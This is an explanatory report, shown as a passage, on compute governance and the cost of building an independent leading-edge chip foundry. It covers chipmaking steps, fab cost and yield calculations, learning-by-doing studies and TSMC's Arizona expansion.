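# The cost of an independent chip foundry and the durability of compute governance

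## What compute governance is and how AI chips are made

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by monitoring who has the chips it runs on, allocating those chips, or denying access to them. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the work of training or running a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is months of work for a building full of specialized chips.

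Those processors come from an industry with few suppliers. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and its factory is called a fab. One foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it prints their finest features with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to keep advanced chips, and the tools for making them, out of China. The policy works only while the suppliers remain few and within reach of the governments that want to use them. Its prospects therefore depend on how much money, skill and time a country would need to make such chips without those suppliers.

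### Why chips offer a handle on AI

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They first compared the inputs to AI. Anyone with a copy of a data set or an algorithm can share it for almost nothing, and no government can recall it after publication. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with a finite output, and two companies cannot use the same output at once. Sastry and colleagues identified four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent.

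Compute is *detectable* because large-scale training needs thousands of chips working together, along with a lot of power and cooling. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling. Satellite images show most data centers of that size. An owner could still put one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which models run there.

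It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a seller can refuse to ship it in the first place.

Compute is also *quantifiable*. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and the links between them. Analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The count gives an upper limit on how much computation a cluster can do in a given time. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it achieves 30% of that in practice, as Sastry and colleagues assumed, 20,000 of them need about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set that number of operations as the reporting threshold for training runs.

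*Supply chain concentration* describes the industry at a particular time, unlike a chip's bulk and speed, which are properties of the hardware. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market for chips at 10 nanometers (nm) and finer, and Samsung had the rest. Sastry and colleagues described concentration as strengthening the other properties. A regulator who wants a register of every AI chip needs figures from only a few factories, and a government that wants to keep chips from someone has only a few sellers to restrict.

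Compute governance includes more than withholding chips. Sastry and colleagues also discussed an international chip registry, reporting duties for cloud companies, processors that stop working when a license lapses, and training runs that start only after several parties approve. Such rules would apply to a small share of the world's chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centers made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

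When supply spreads, these properties weaken to different degrees. Large sites remain mostly detectable, because a data center full of Chinese-made processors still draws power and is still visible from above. The owner of a chip can still exclude users, but a foreign government can no longer keep the owner from getting the chip, and this is the loss of excludability that matters for export controls. Quantifiability weakens less obviously. Anyone who gets a sample chip can measure its speed, but the number of chips has to be estimated once the factory reports to nobody outside the country.

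Export controls may themselves encourage the spread of chipmaking. Sastry and colleagues conceded that restricting China's access to AI chips strengthens its economic reasons to build a supply chain free of US involvement, which could eventually reduce the ability to govern AI through compute. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thought the US controls had worked reasonably well so far, but that each further measure adds to this incentive. Ball considered a Chinese leading-edge chip industry inevitable and thought that once it exists, compute governance would no longer work as a tool of foreign policy.

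The causal part of this objection should be treated with caution, because China had made chip self-sufficiency a national goal years before 2022. Ball also calls the outcome inevitable without saying when it will happen, and a control that lasts twenty years is a very different policy from one that lasts three.

### From design to finished processor

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia is the leading designer and had over 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, though Google, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips. Designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a description of what a circuit should do into a layout of billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called core intellectual property. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, used industry data from about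 2021 to put the American share of EDA software at 96% and the joint American and British share of core intellectual property at 95%. Despite these shares, Lin thought design might be harder to control over the long term, because software and licenses are easier to transfer than machines.

The finished layout goes onto photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. From here on the work is physical. The fab builds the chip up on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across, and goes through much the same cycle for layer after layer:

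1. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film of material.
2. A resist-processing tool, or track, spreads a light-sensitive coating (the photoresist) on top.
3. A lithography machine shines light through the photomask, shrinks the image and prints it on the coating, then moves the wafer along and prints the next copy.
4. An etching tool carves the printed pattern into the film, and a cleaning tool strips off what is left of the photoresist.
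5. Where the layer needs it, an implanter fires electrically charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, which is how transistors come about.
6. A polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer. The trade name for this is chemical mechanical planarization, or CMP.

ASML puts the whole process at thousands of steps.

Lithography does most to decide how small the features can be. The governing relation is the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Lithography principles* introduces as the equation that sets the size of a transistor:

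smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a dense pattern in a single exposure. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use 193 nm light. The best of them, immersion machines, hold water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and puts the limit at about 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and, with the usual NA of 0.33, have a limit of about 10 nm.

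A fab without EUV can still print features finer than 36 nm by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* explains that at 7 nm one EUV exposure can replace three or four DUV cycles, and that 5 nm production without EUV might take as many as a hundred steps. Each added pass takes machine time and is another chance to misalign the pattern. The lack of EUV therefore raises the cost of advanced chips and lowers their quality before it makes them impossible to produce. Lin noted that SMIC, China's largest foundry, was widely reported to have used DUV machines to make the 7 nm chips in Huawei's phones.

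Terms like "7 nm" name a process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology. The number once matched a real dimension on the chip. It is now only a label, though a smaller number still means a more advanced process. TSMC's newest node in 2026 is 2 nm, which brought in 8% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter, compared with 33% for 3 nm and 28% for 5 nm (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*).

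TechInsights' *Solid CSUB Rebound* (2025) lists five companies at the top of the market for chipmaking machines: ASML, the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML was the sole producer of EUV machines in November 2025, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025). In Lin's data, Nikon of Japan makes about 9% of immersion DUV machines and ASML makes the rest. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, supplied 96% of the tracks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has calculated newer market shares by country for several kinds of tool.

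| Tool | Leading suppliers in 2024 | China in 2024 | China's change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 4% at most | close to zero |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15% | 7% | +6 points |
| Dry etching (with gas instead of liquid) | United States 59%, Japan 29% | 11% | +9 points |
| CMP | United States 60% | about 11% (2023) | +8 points |
| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | United States 65%, Japan 15% | 7% | +4 points |

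These are shares of revenue from tools for both old and new process nodes, so an 11% share of etching does not mean that Chinese tools do a tenth of the etching at the leading edge. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one atomic layer at a time and matters most for the newest chips, China held less than 1%. The shares could also understate China's capability. CSET points out that the data leave out tools a conglomerate develops only for its own use, and sales lag behind technical progress.

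TSMC's share of the overall foundry market rose to a record 72.5% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was next at 5.9%, followed by SMIC at 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

A fab's capacity is usually stated in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process. Its chip output depends just as much on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer has room for about 60 processors as large as the H100. A fab that starts 10,000 such wafers a month produces about 300,000 working processors at a 50% yield and 150,000 at a 25% yield, with the same machines and at nearly the same cost.

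To be of much use for AI, a processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so chipmakers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside it. Three companies make nearly all HBM. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) put SK hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (the sum is 101% because of rounding). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the bank Bernstein, based on regional export statistics, that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. The order hardly matters for governance, because two of the companies are South Korean and the third is American.

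The last stage is packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and its HBM on a shared base with very dense wiring, encloses them and tests the result. TSMC does much of this advanced packaging itself. Among packaging specialists, MacroPolo names ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China. China's existing industry is strongest in packaging. By CSET's count, four of the ten largest contract packaging and test companies in 2024 had their headquarters in China.

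### A new foundry and a separate supply chain

Suppose a company in a third country opens a fab that can match TSMC, using lithography machines from ASML, deposition and etching tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research, and tracks from Tokyo Electron. Such a fab is a *new foundry*. It would weaken TSMC's hold on the market by giving Nvidia an alternative, and a war over Taiwan would do less damage to the world's supply of chips. But the American, Dutch and Japanese governments could still decide whether the fab gets its machines, and they could attach conditions about who may buy its chips. They would keep about as much control as before but have one more factory to monitor.

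A *separate supply chain* is a foundry together with tools, memory and materials that outside governments cannot cut off. Only such a chain escapes their control, and building one is a far larger undertaking than building a fab, which already costs tens of billions of dollars. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports 5,100 suppliers and €4.7 billion of research and development in a single year, and ASML covers only one part of the chipmaking cycle. The builder has to replace every foreign product that someone might withhold, because the controlling governments keep their leverage as long as they control one product the builder cannot do without.

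A country's dependence on a technology is a matter of degree, however, as multipatterning shows. A substitute that wastes money and machine time may be good enough for a state willing to pay.

China today lies between the two cases. Its fabs are full of imported machines, and it is still buying more. Chinese customers bought 41% of the systems ASML sold in 2024, by unit, and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Those are mostly older types, for chips behind the leading edge. SMIC's rising market share is poor evidence of independence, since SMIC could gain share for years using Dutch and American equipment. The origin of the fabs' tools and of the HBM used with the processors is better evidence.

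The same purchases limit what foreign governments can do. Machines that ASML has already delivered keep printing wafers. Blocking further sales slows the growth of Chinese output, and withholding spare parts and service engineers gradually degrades the existing machines, but neither stops production immediately.

### Two aims and two kinds of regime

Compute governance is durable for a given aim as long as the chips outside its reach remain too few to defeat that aim. Its durability can differ a good deal from one aim to another.

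One aim of compute governance is *denying a capability*, which means keeping a rival from ever reaching a certain level of AI. Another is *preserving a lead*, which means keeping the rival behind the leader, whatever level the rival reaches. R is the compute the rival can obtain, L is the compute the leader can obtain, and N is the amount the capability requires. Denial holds while R is smaller than N. The lead, to the extent that it depends on compute, holds while R is a small fraction of L.

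Algorithmic progress separates the two. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so N falls. Suppose, purely for illustration, that N halves every year and the rival starts with an eighth of the compute it needs. After three years it has enough without acquiring another chip, and denial has failed. If L has grown tenfold in the meantime, the gap in compute is ten times wider than it was. Sastry and colleagues made this point in terms of absolute and relative capabilities. They argued that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, a small number of developers will probably build the best ones, and governments can still regulate those developers through their chips.

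The aim of the US controls is disputed. Ball observes that even leading advocates tend to agree that the controls will not stop China from developing frontier models, the most capable of their day. These advocates hope instead to deny China an AI ecosystem, the benefit of running AI throughout an economy, which requires a very large number of chips. Ball finds this sensible up to a point. But if frontier AI is a kind of weapon, a rival needs only enough chips for a few such models, and having more chips than the rival offers little protection.

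Regimes also differ in whether the rival consents. *Controls imposed on a rival* depend on excluding it, so they fail once a separate supply chain is large enough. *Limits agreed with a rival* depend on verification. Each side declares its fabs and data centers, accepts some form of inspection, and keeps to a ceiling or a set of rules. A Chinese supply chain would then be one more thing to inspect. Such an agreement relies on detectability and quantifiability, which weaken less than excludability when supply spreads.

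States want checks that are reliable but protect their secrets, and arms control offers some precedent. Sastry and colleagues point to the "information barriers" that nuclear inspectors have developed, which confirm that a warhead meets the terms of a treaty and reveal little else about it. Ball's conclusion that compute governance stops working once China has its own chip industry is therefore a strong argument against imposed controls but a much weaker one against limits that China has accepted. An agreement would still be vulnerable to undeclared chips, and the number a country could make depends on how many fabs and tools it has that outsiders cannot count.

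## Cost accounts of a leading-edge foundry

Foundries add leading-edge capacity in modules, each a cleanroom with a full set of tools. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* puts a 2 nm-class module that can start about 20,000 wafers a month at $25 billion to $35 billion. This covers the building and the tools, but not the research behind the process, the staff or the wafers lost while production gets going. The figure also applies only if ASML, Applied Materials and the other toolmakers are willing to sell, so it is the price of a new foundry that relies on existing suppliers. A separate supply chain would cost more, and it has no comparable list price.

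### What the money buys

Most of the cost of building a leading-edge fab goes on tools. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts equipment at about 80% of a fab's initial cost. Semiconductor Digest reports that Exyte, a company that builds fabs, puts the total at more than $20 billion, with $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility and most of the rest for some 2,000 process tools. The share spent on tools is sometimes lower. Samsung committed at least $17 billion to its plant in Taylor, Texas, and Quartz (2026) reports that $11 billion of that, or 65%, is for machinery and equipment.

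Quartz puts lithography at 20% of the cost of the whole plant, and SemiAnalysis puts it at 22% of spending on wafer-processing tools. ASML has published a higher share, which SemiAnalysis rejected after comparing the revenues of the main toolmakers. Applying these shares to a mid-priced module gives a rough breakdown of its cost.

| Part of a $30 billion module | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building, with its air, water and gas systems | $6–9 billion | 20–30% of the total |
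| Lithography machines | $5–6 billion | a fifth of the total, or 22% of the tools |
| All other tools | $15–19 billion | the remainder |

A standard EUV machine costs about $183 million, so a lithography budget of $5.5 billion would buy at most 30. The fab would also need other lithography machines, but even 15 EUV machines would be about a third of the 44 that ASML sold in 2024. A newcomer with money and permission to buy would still have to wait behind TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

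ASML's newest EUV machines cost about $380 million each. They have a larger numerical aperture and print finer features, but a 2 nm fab does not need them. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company would start using them in 2030 (张, *台积电法说会*). An older cost estimate assumed earlier adoption. BCG, a consulting firm, estimated the ten-year cost of a leading-edge fab completed in 2026, including operation, at $35 billion to $43 billion, and named early adoption of these machines as one of the main reasons for the increase over earlier fabs.

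The largest item in the breakdown is tools other than EUV machines. A country that built its own EUV machines, which are among the hardest products to copy, would still need to obtain deposition, etching, inspection and cleaning tools worth about three times as much.

The building is expensive because it has to keep the air almost free of particles and deliver extremely pure gases. BCG found that very few companies can install such systems to the required standard. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical, somewhat cheaper fab with 1,200 tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment that takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build. BCG estimates that extending an existing site rather than starting on empty land saves one to two years.

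Wages are a small part of a fab's costs once it is running. SemiAnalysis attributes more than 60% of operating costs to materials, chemicals, tool maintenance and energy, most of which cost about the same everywhere. BCG expected labor costs to stay fairly stable from one node to the next, because leading-edge fabs are already highly automated, while maintenance costs keep rising. Low engineering wages therefore save a country little. It needs engineers with experience, which the accounts do not list as a separate item.

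Process research costs about as much as a module. TSMC spent $6.4 billion on research and development in 2024, according to the International Center for Law & Economics white paper *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, Wei said that developing a new node, building the capacity and bringing it to volume now takes five to seven years. Five years at the 2024 rate comes to $32 billion. That sum also covers packaging and older processes, so a company working on a single node could spend less, though it would start with far less knowledge than TSMC.

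The last cost is ramp-up losses. A new production line has all its machines from the first day but initially produces few good wafers. TSMC expected the start of 2 nm production to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026, which is $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) confirms that the margin fell as 2 nm shipments grew. The margin was still 66.4% because TSMC could spread the loss over older, very profitable nodes, which a newcomer would not have.

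### TSMC's budget and Rock's law

TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, about the price of two modules. Between 70% and 80% of it, or $42 billion to $51 billion, is for advanced processes. Most of the rest is for packaging, testing, photomasks and specialty chips. Before July, the 2026 budget was $52 billion to $56 billion. Analysts' average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, and UBS's is $90 billion.

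A state that wants AI chips for its own use does not have to match TSMC's budget, which is a better guide to the cost of staying the world's leading supplier than to the cost of entry. Besides AI chips, TSMC makes the processors for most of the world's advanced phones, and smartphones brought in 22% of its revenue in the second quarter.

The cost of entry has risen for more than half a century. According to *Rock's law*, the cost of a fab doubles every four years. Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, recounts that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore stated the rule and attributed it to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, written by Brian Potter and reposted by Nenni, puts the cost of a fab around 1970 at about $4 million. Doubling every four years since then would give about $66 billion in 2026. A $30 billion module implies a doubling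 time closer to four years and four months, so the rule has held up well for such a crude one. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and a modern fab also processes much larger wafers, so the real increase is smaller than they suggest.

Rock's law describes the rising cost of building a fab. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) pointed out that the cost per transistor kept falling as fabs grew more expensive, because each fab produced so many more transistors. This combination drives out small producers. If they build a cheaper, older fab to save money, their transistors cost more than their larger rivals'.

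As the cost of entry rises relative to the market, fewer suppliers can recover it. Suppose a node earns its suppliers a combined $120 billion over its life, after the running costs of making the chips, and each supplier must spend $30 billion on research and fabs before it sells anything. At most four suppliers can recover their money. If the entry cost doubles and the market does not grow, at most two can. Demand for chips has grown enormously, but for most of the industry's history the entry cost at the leading edge has grown faster.

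ICLE traces the foundry model to the rising cost of fabs. Until the 1980s, firms such as Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments designed their chips and made them in their own fabs. As fabs became more expensive, companies could not afford to leave them partly idle, and few sold enough chips to fill one. A foundry could keep its machines busy by pooling orders from many designers. Designers such as Nvidia could then pay by the wafer and avoid the fixed cost of a fab. Only Samsung and Intel still compete with TSMC near the leading edge.

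In ICLE's view, chipmakers compete afresh at each new node, so a high market share is a temporary reward for winning at the last one. Intel's loss of the lead partly supports this. But TSMC's share of the foundry market reached a record in 2026, and the company pays for each new node from the profits of the previous one. Its capital spending has stayed at around 30% of revenue over the past three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. A newcomer would have to borrow the money or get it from a government.

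### Capital cost per wafer

Fixed costs become easier to compare when spread over the wafers a fab produces:

capital cost per wafer = cost of the module / (wafer starts per month × months of use × share of capacity used)

At full use, a $30 billion module starts 20,000 wafers a month, or 1.2 million over five years, so its capital cost is $25,000 per wafer. At half use, it processes 600,000 wafers at a capital cost of $50,000 each. A foundry without enough customers can therefore have twice the capital cost per wafer of a rival with identical machines and equally good engineers.

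The calculation leaves out materials, energy, maintenance, staff and research. It also excludes interest, which at 5% a year would raise the $25,000 to about $29,000. It assumes full output from the first month, although a fab takes a year or more to reach full output.

The five-year life, on the other hand, overstates the capital cost. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC's 3 nm process reuses 85% to 90% of the tools for its 5 nm process, and the company is converting some 5 nm lines to 3 nm. If the module runs for ten years, the capital cost per wafer falls to $12,500. A country that cannot buy new machines has a strong reason to run its old ones that long, provided it can get spare parts.

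The estimate of $30 billion for 20,000 wafer starts a month may be too high for an experienced builder. An older estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies, reported by Tom's Hardware, put a 2 nm fab at $28 billion for 50,000 wafer starts a month. Over five years, that is about $9,300 per wafer, compared with $25,000 under the $30 billion estimate. TSMC's spending suggests that the cost in Taiwan is between the two. Tom's Hardware inferred that the company would reach about 90,000 wafer starts a month at 2 nm by the end of 2026. Under the higher estimate, this capacity would have cost $135 billion, more than half of the nearly $240 billion that TSMC spent on all expansion in ten years. Under the lower estimate, it would have cost about $50 billion.

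The higher price comes from an article about Arizona, where construction is expensive, but it is probably still the better guide to a newcomer's costs. BCG found that established manufacturers with experienced workers and partners build faster and more cheaply, and a newcomer has neither.

### Yield and the number of wafers a state needs

Wafer costs turn into chip costs through yield, which depends strongly on the size of the chip. Suppose that flaws land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimeter, and that a single flaw ruins a chip. Divide a chip of area A into n tiny patches. Each patch has a chance of about A·D/n of containing a flaw, so the chance that all n patches are clean is (1 − A·D/n)ⁿ. As the patches shrink and n grows, this expression approaches

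Y = exp(−A·D)

where Y is the yield. Take a defect density of 0.26 per cm² as an example. A phone chip of 137 mm² has A·D = 0.36 and a yield of 70%. An AI chip of 800 mm² has A·D = 2.08 and a yield of 12%. The process is the same in both cases, so a foundry can make phone chips at a tolerable cost and still waste seven out of eight large AI chips.

The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large chips, because real flaws tend to cluster and several flaws on one chip ruin only that chip. A common correction for clustering, Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α) with α = 2, doubles the AI chip's yield to 24% and raises the phone chip's only to 72%. Designers can also include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. Another option is to split the processor into two chips of 400 mm², each with a yield of 35% under the simple formula, and discard the bad ones before joining the good ones in a package.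 This nearly triples the usable output of a wafer but complicates packaging.

Even the pessimistic yield does not demand many wafers. For a wafer of diameter d, a standard approximation for the number of whole chips is

chips per wafer = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the chip, and the second subtracts the chips that the round edge cuts off. With d = 300 mm and A = 814 mm², the size of an H100, the result is 63 chips per wafer. At a 12% yield, about 7.6 of them work. A state that wants 100,000 good processors therefore needs about 13,000 wafers, less than a month's output from one module.

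At a 12% yield, the wafers needed for 100,000 working processors carry about $330 million of capital cost, at $25,000 per wafer. That is $3,300 per working chip, compared with about $570 at a 70% yield. The poor yield costs the state some $270 million, which is 1% of what it paid for the module. The barrier at this scale is the fixed cost of entry. A company selling at market prices might go bankrupt at that yield, but a government that wants the chips for military or research use can pay the extra cost.

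Poor yield matters more when the state wants millions of processors. One module running all year at a 12% yield produces 1.8 million good chips of this size, and at 70% it would produce 10.6 million. To match that higher output at a 12% yield, the state would need almost six modules, at a cost of about $175 billion. Poor yield is a weak obstacle to reaching a fixed amount of compute, but a much stronger one to keeping up with a leader whose supply keeps growing. In both cases the processors still need HBM and packaging.

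### How foundries learn

The defect density falls as engineers identify the causes of defects. A modern process has about 5,000 steps. If each step ruins one chip in 10,000, 61% of chips survive, but if each ruins one in 1,000, fewer than 1% do. Much of a foundry's know-how consists of thousands of small corrections that keep these losses down, and economists have tried to measure how fast companies acquire this know-how.

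Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. In that industry up to 90% of a new product's chips could be faulty at first, and experience could bring the failure rate below 10%. They had quarterly shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips, along with average prices. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them. In their model each firm chooses how much to produce, knowing that more output lowers the price for everyone, and its marginal cost c then follows from the price p, its market share s and the price elasticity of demand η:

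c = p × (1 + s/η)

Irwin and Klenow took the price elasticity of demand, η, to be −1.8, so a firm with a fifth of the market has a marginal cost of about 89% of the price. This cost is net of the value of what the firm learns from making one more chip, so a firm may sell a new product below its current cost of production. They then estimated how costs fell with experience, which they defined as a firm's own cumulative output plus a fraction of other firms'.

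Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience, ranging from 10% to 27% across the generations. Firms learned about three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit of another firm's, and whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad made no clear difference. Because the rest of the world usually produced more than three times as much as any one firm, firms still learned more in total from others' output than from their own.

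These estimates give a rough measure of a newcomer's cost disadvantage. Suppose the leader has made 100 units and the newcomer one. If the newcomer learns only from its own output, its costs are 4.4 times the leader's. If it also gains 30% of the leader's experience, its costs are only about 1.5 times as high. On these assumptions, being cut off from others' knowledge raises a newcomer's costs more than starting late does.

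Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread. It might have spread through engineers who changed jobs, joint ventures or informal exchanges. Their estimates of the spillovers became precise only after they simplified their assumption about how costs evolve. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, found smaller learning effects after accounting for each firm selling several products. The effects were largest early in a product's life.

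Whether experience carries over from one chip generation to the next matters a great deal to a country trying to catch up. Irwin and Klenow found only weak carryover, and in just two of the seven generations. If they are right, latecomers get a fairly fresh start with every new node. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found pervasive learning across generations of EPROMs, another type of memory chip, which favors incumbents. Both studies concern memory chips from decades ago, whereas AI processors are logic chips.

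Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used more relevant data, from confidential records of foundry orders between 2004 and 2019. They estimated demand for each type of wafer, inferred costs from prices much as Irwin and Klenow had done, and allowed for differences in wages, in chip complexity and between suppliers. In their model, a foundry's experience with one process could come from its own past output of that process, its output of other processes, or other countries' output of the same process.

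Goldberg and colleagues found a learning rate of about 22%, close to the older figure. Foundries also applied what they learned on one process to their others, which supports Gruber's view that incumbents carry an advantage forward. Spillovers across borders were substantial, and the estimated learning effects were much smaller when the model left them out. The data give only each foundry's country, so the model treats each country as a single firm and cannot separate TSMC from its smaller Taiwanese competitors. The data also end before the strictest US controls.

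Goldberg and colleagues combined this with a history of government support for the industry. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, whether through investment, licensing or joint research. They also concluded that China's subsidies were comparable to those of other countries relative to the size of its market, and that poorer access to foreign technology explains why similar policies brought China less success than its neighbors. The subsidy comparison is uncertain because much of China's support comes from local governments and is hard to measure. If China spent much more than they could see, its slower progress is even stronger evidence that money does not replace access to foreign technology.

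Goldberg and colleagues stress that companies choose to share this knowledge and can stop. The spillovers they measured may come from customers who order from several foundries, toolmakers that serve all of them, and engineers who move abroad. Export controls can block some of these sources. A newcomer under controls could still learn from patents, published research and former employees, so it probably falls between the two cases in the calculation above.

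*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that yields improved through deliberate work, not automatically with volume. Some of what engineers learned while developing a process applied only at the site where they developed it, and was lost when the company moved the process to another factory. This limits what a rival could gain by stealing a recipe. TSMC has reorganized its work to reduce the loss from such transfers by bringing its research and factory teams together and running its large fabs on common recipes and settings. It says that it transferred its 2 nm process to production 20% faster than its 3 nm process. It planned to start production in five fab phases within the first year, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the data from several simultaneous ramps may speed up learning in all of them.

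### Whether money alone buys entry

Asked in July 2026 about Samsung's large profits and the US government's support for Intel, C.C. Wei of TSMC said that money was welcome but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered most. He has an interest in saying so, but Intel's record supports him. Intel spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2024, more than twice as much as TSMC, though some of that went to designing chips, which TSMC does not do. Intel had lost the manufacturing lead after trouble with its 10 nm process, and a shortage of money was not the reason.

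A state that builds its own foundry depends less on customer trust. Nvidia will not move its best products to a foundry that might deliver late, but a government can require its own companies to use a domestic foundry and can cover their losses. This removes one of Wei's three obstacles and guarantees the orders that keep the machines busy. The state still needs the technology and the manufacturing skill.

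Independence costs far more than a module. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim, the former chief economist of the US program that subsidized domestic fabs, recalled officials asking whether its $39 billion could end the country's reliance on China and Taiwan. He told them it could not, but that $3 trillion might. The $3 trillion was a remark, not an estimate, and he was talking about supplying all kinds of chips to a very large economy. Still, the $39 billion would have paid for at least one complete module at the prices above, so a single module solves little of the problem. Taiwanese suppliers told Kim they would rather export to the United States until it had a third new fab, because there was not enough business to justify local factories before then.

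Even a perfect account of TSMC's spending would leave two gaps. First, its prices apply only to buyers whom the toolmakers are allowed to serve. China cannot buy EUV machines and would have to develop its own, and TSMC's books contain no information about what that would cost. Second, the account covers a company that succeeded and omits firms that spent billions and gave up, so it is little help in estimating the odds that another company would succeed by spending the same amount.

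## Case histories of new foundries

Several companies and one superpower have tried to reach or regain the leading edge of chipmaking, and their records give some idea of how likely a new foundry is to succeed. TSMC's Arizona site is the easiest case, because the company already had the process, engineers and customers, and toolmakers were willing to sell to it. TSMC still took about four and a half years to go from the decision to volume production.

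### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for a $12 billion project, planned as a single fab opening in 2024. The plan grew to $65 billion, then to $165 billion in March 2025. The total has been $265 billion since July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, and covers 12 facilities, some of which are packaging plants. Most of this is a promise to spend over many years.

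TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Neither the city nor TSMC gives a yield figure, and both benefit from reporting good news. But Nvidia has its AI processors made there, which it would be unlikely to do if yields were poor.

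TSMC had been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan since about 2022, so it did not have to invent anything for this fab. It spent the time on construction, installing tools and training a new workforce. In 2023 it postponed the opening to 2025 because it could not find enough people in Arizona who knew how to install the equipment, though it beat the revised date slightly. TSMC sent 500 extra workers from Taiwan to finish the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. It also sent several hundred newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, many for a year or more, to learn on a working production line.

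Intel invented the transfer method, called "copy exactly", in the 1980s. *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, in American Affairs, describes how the company brings a process up to a high yield at one fab, then reproduces that line elsewhere with the same equipment and steps. This requires a finished line to copy and people who have run it.

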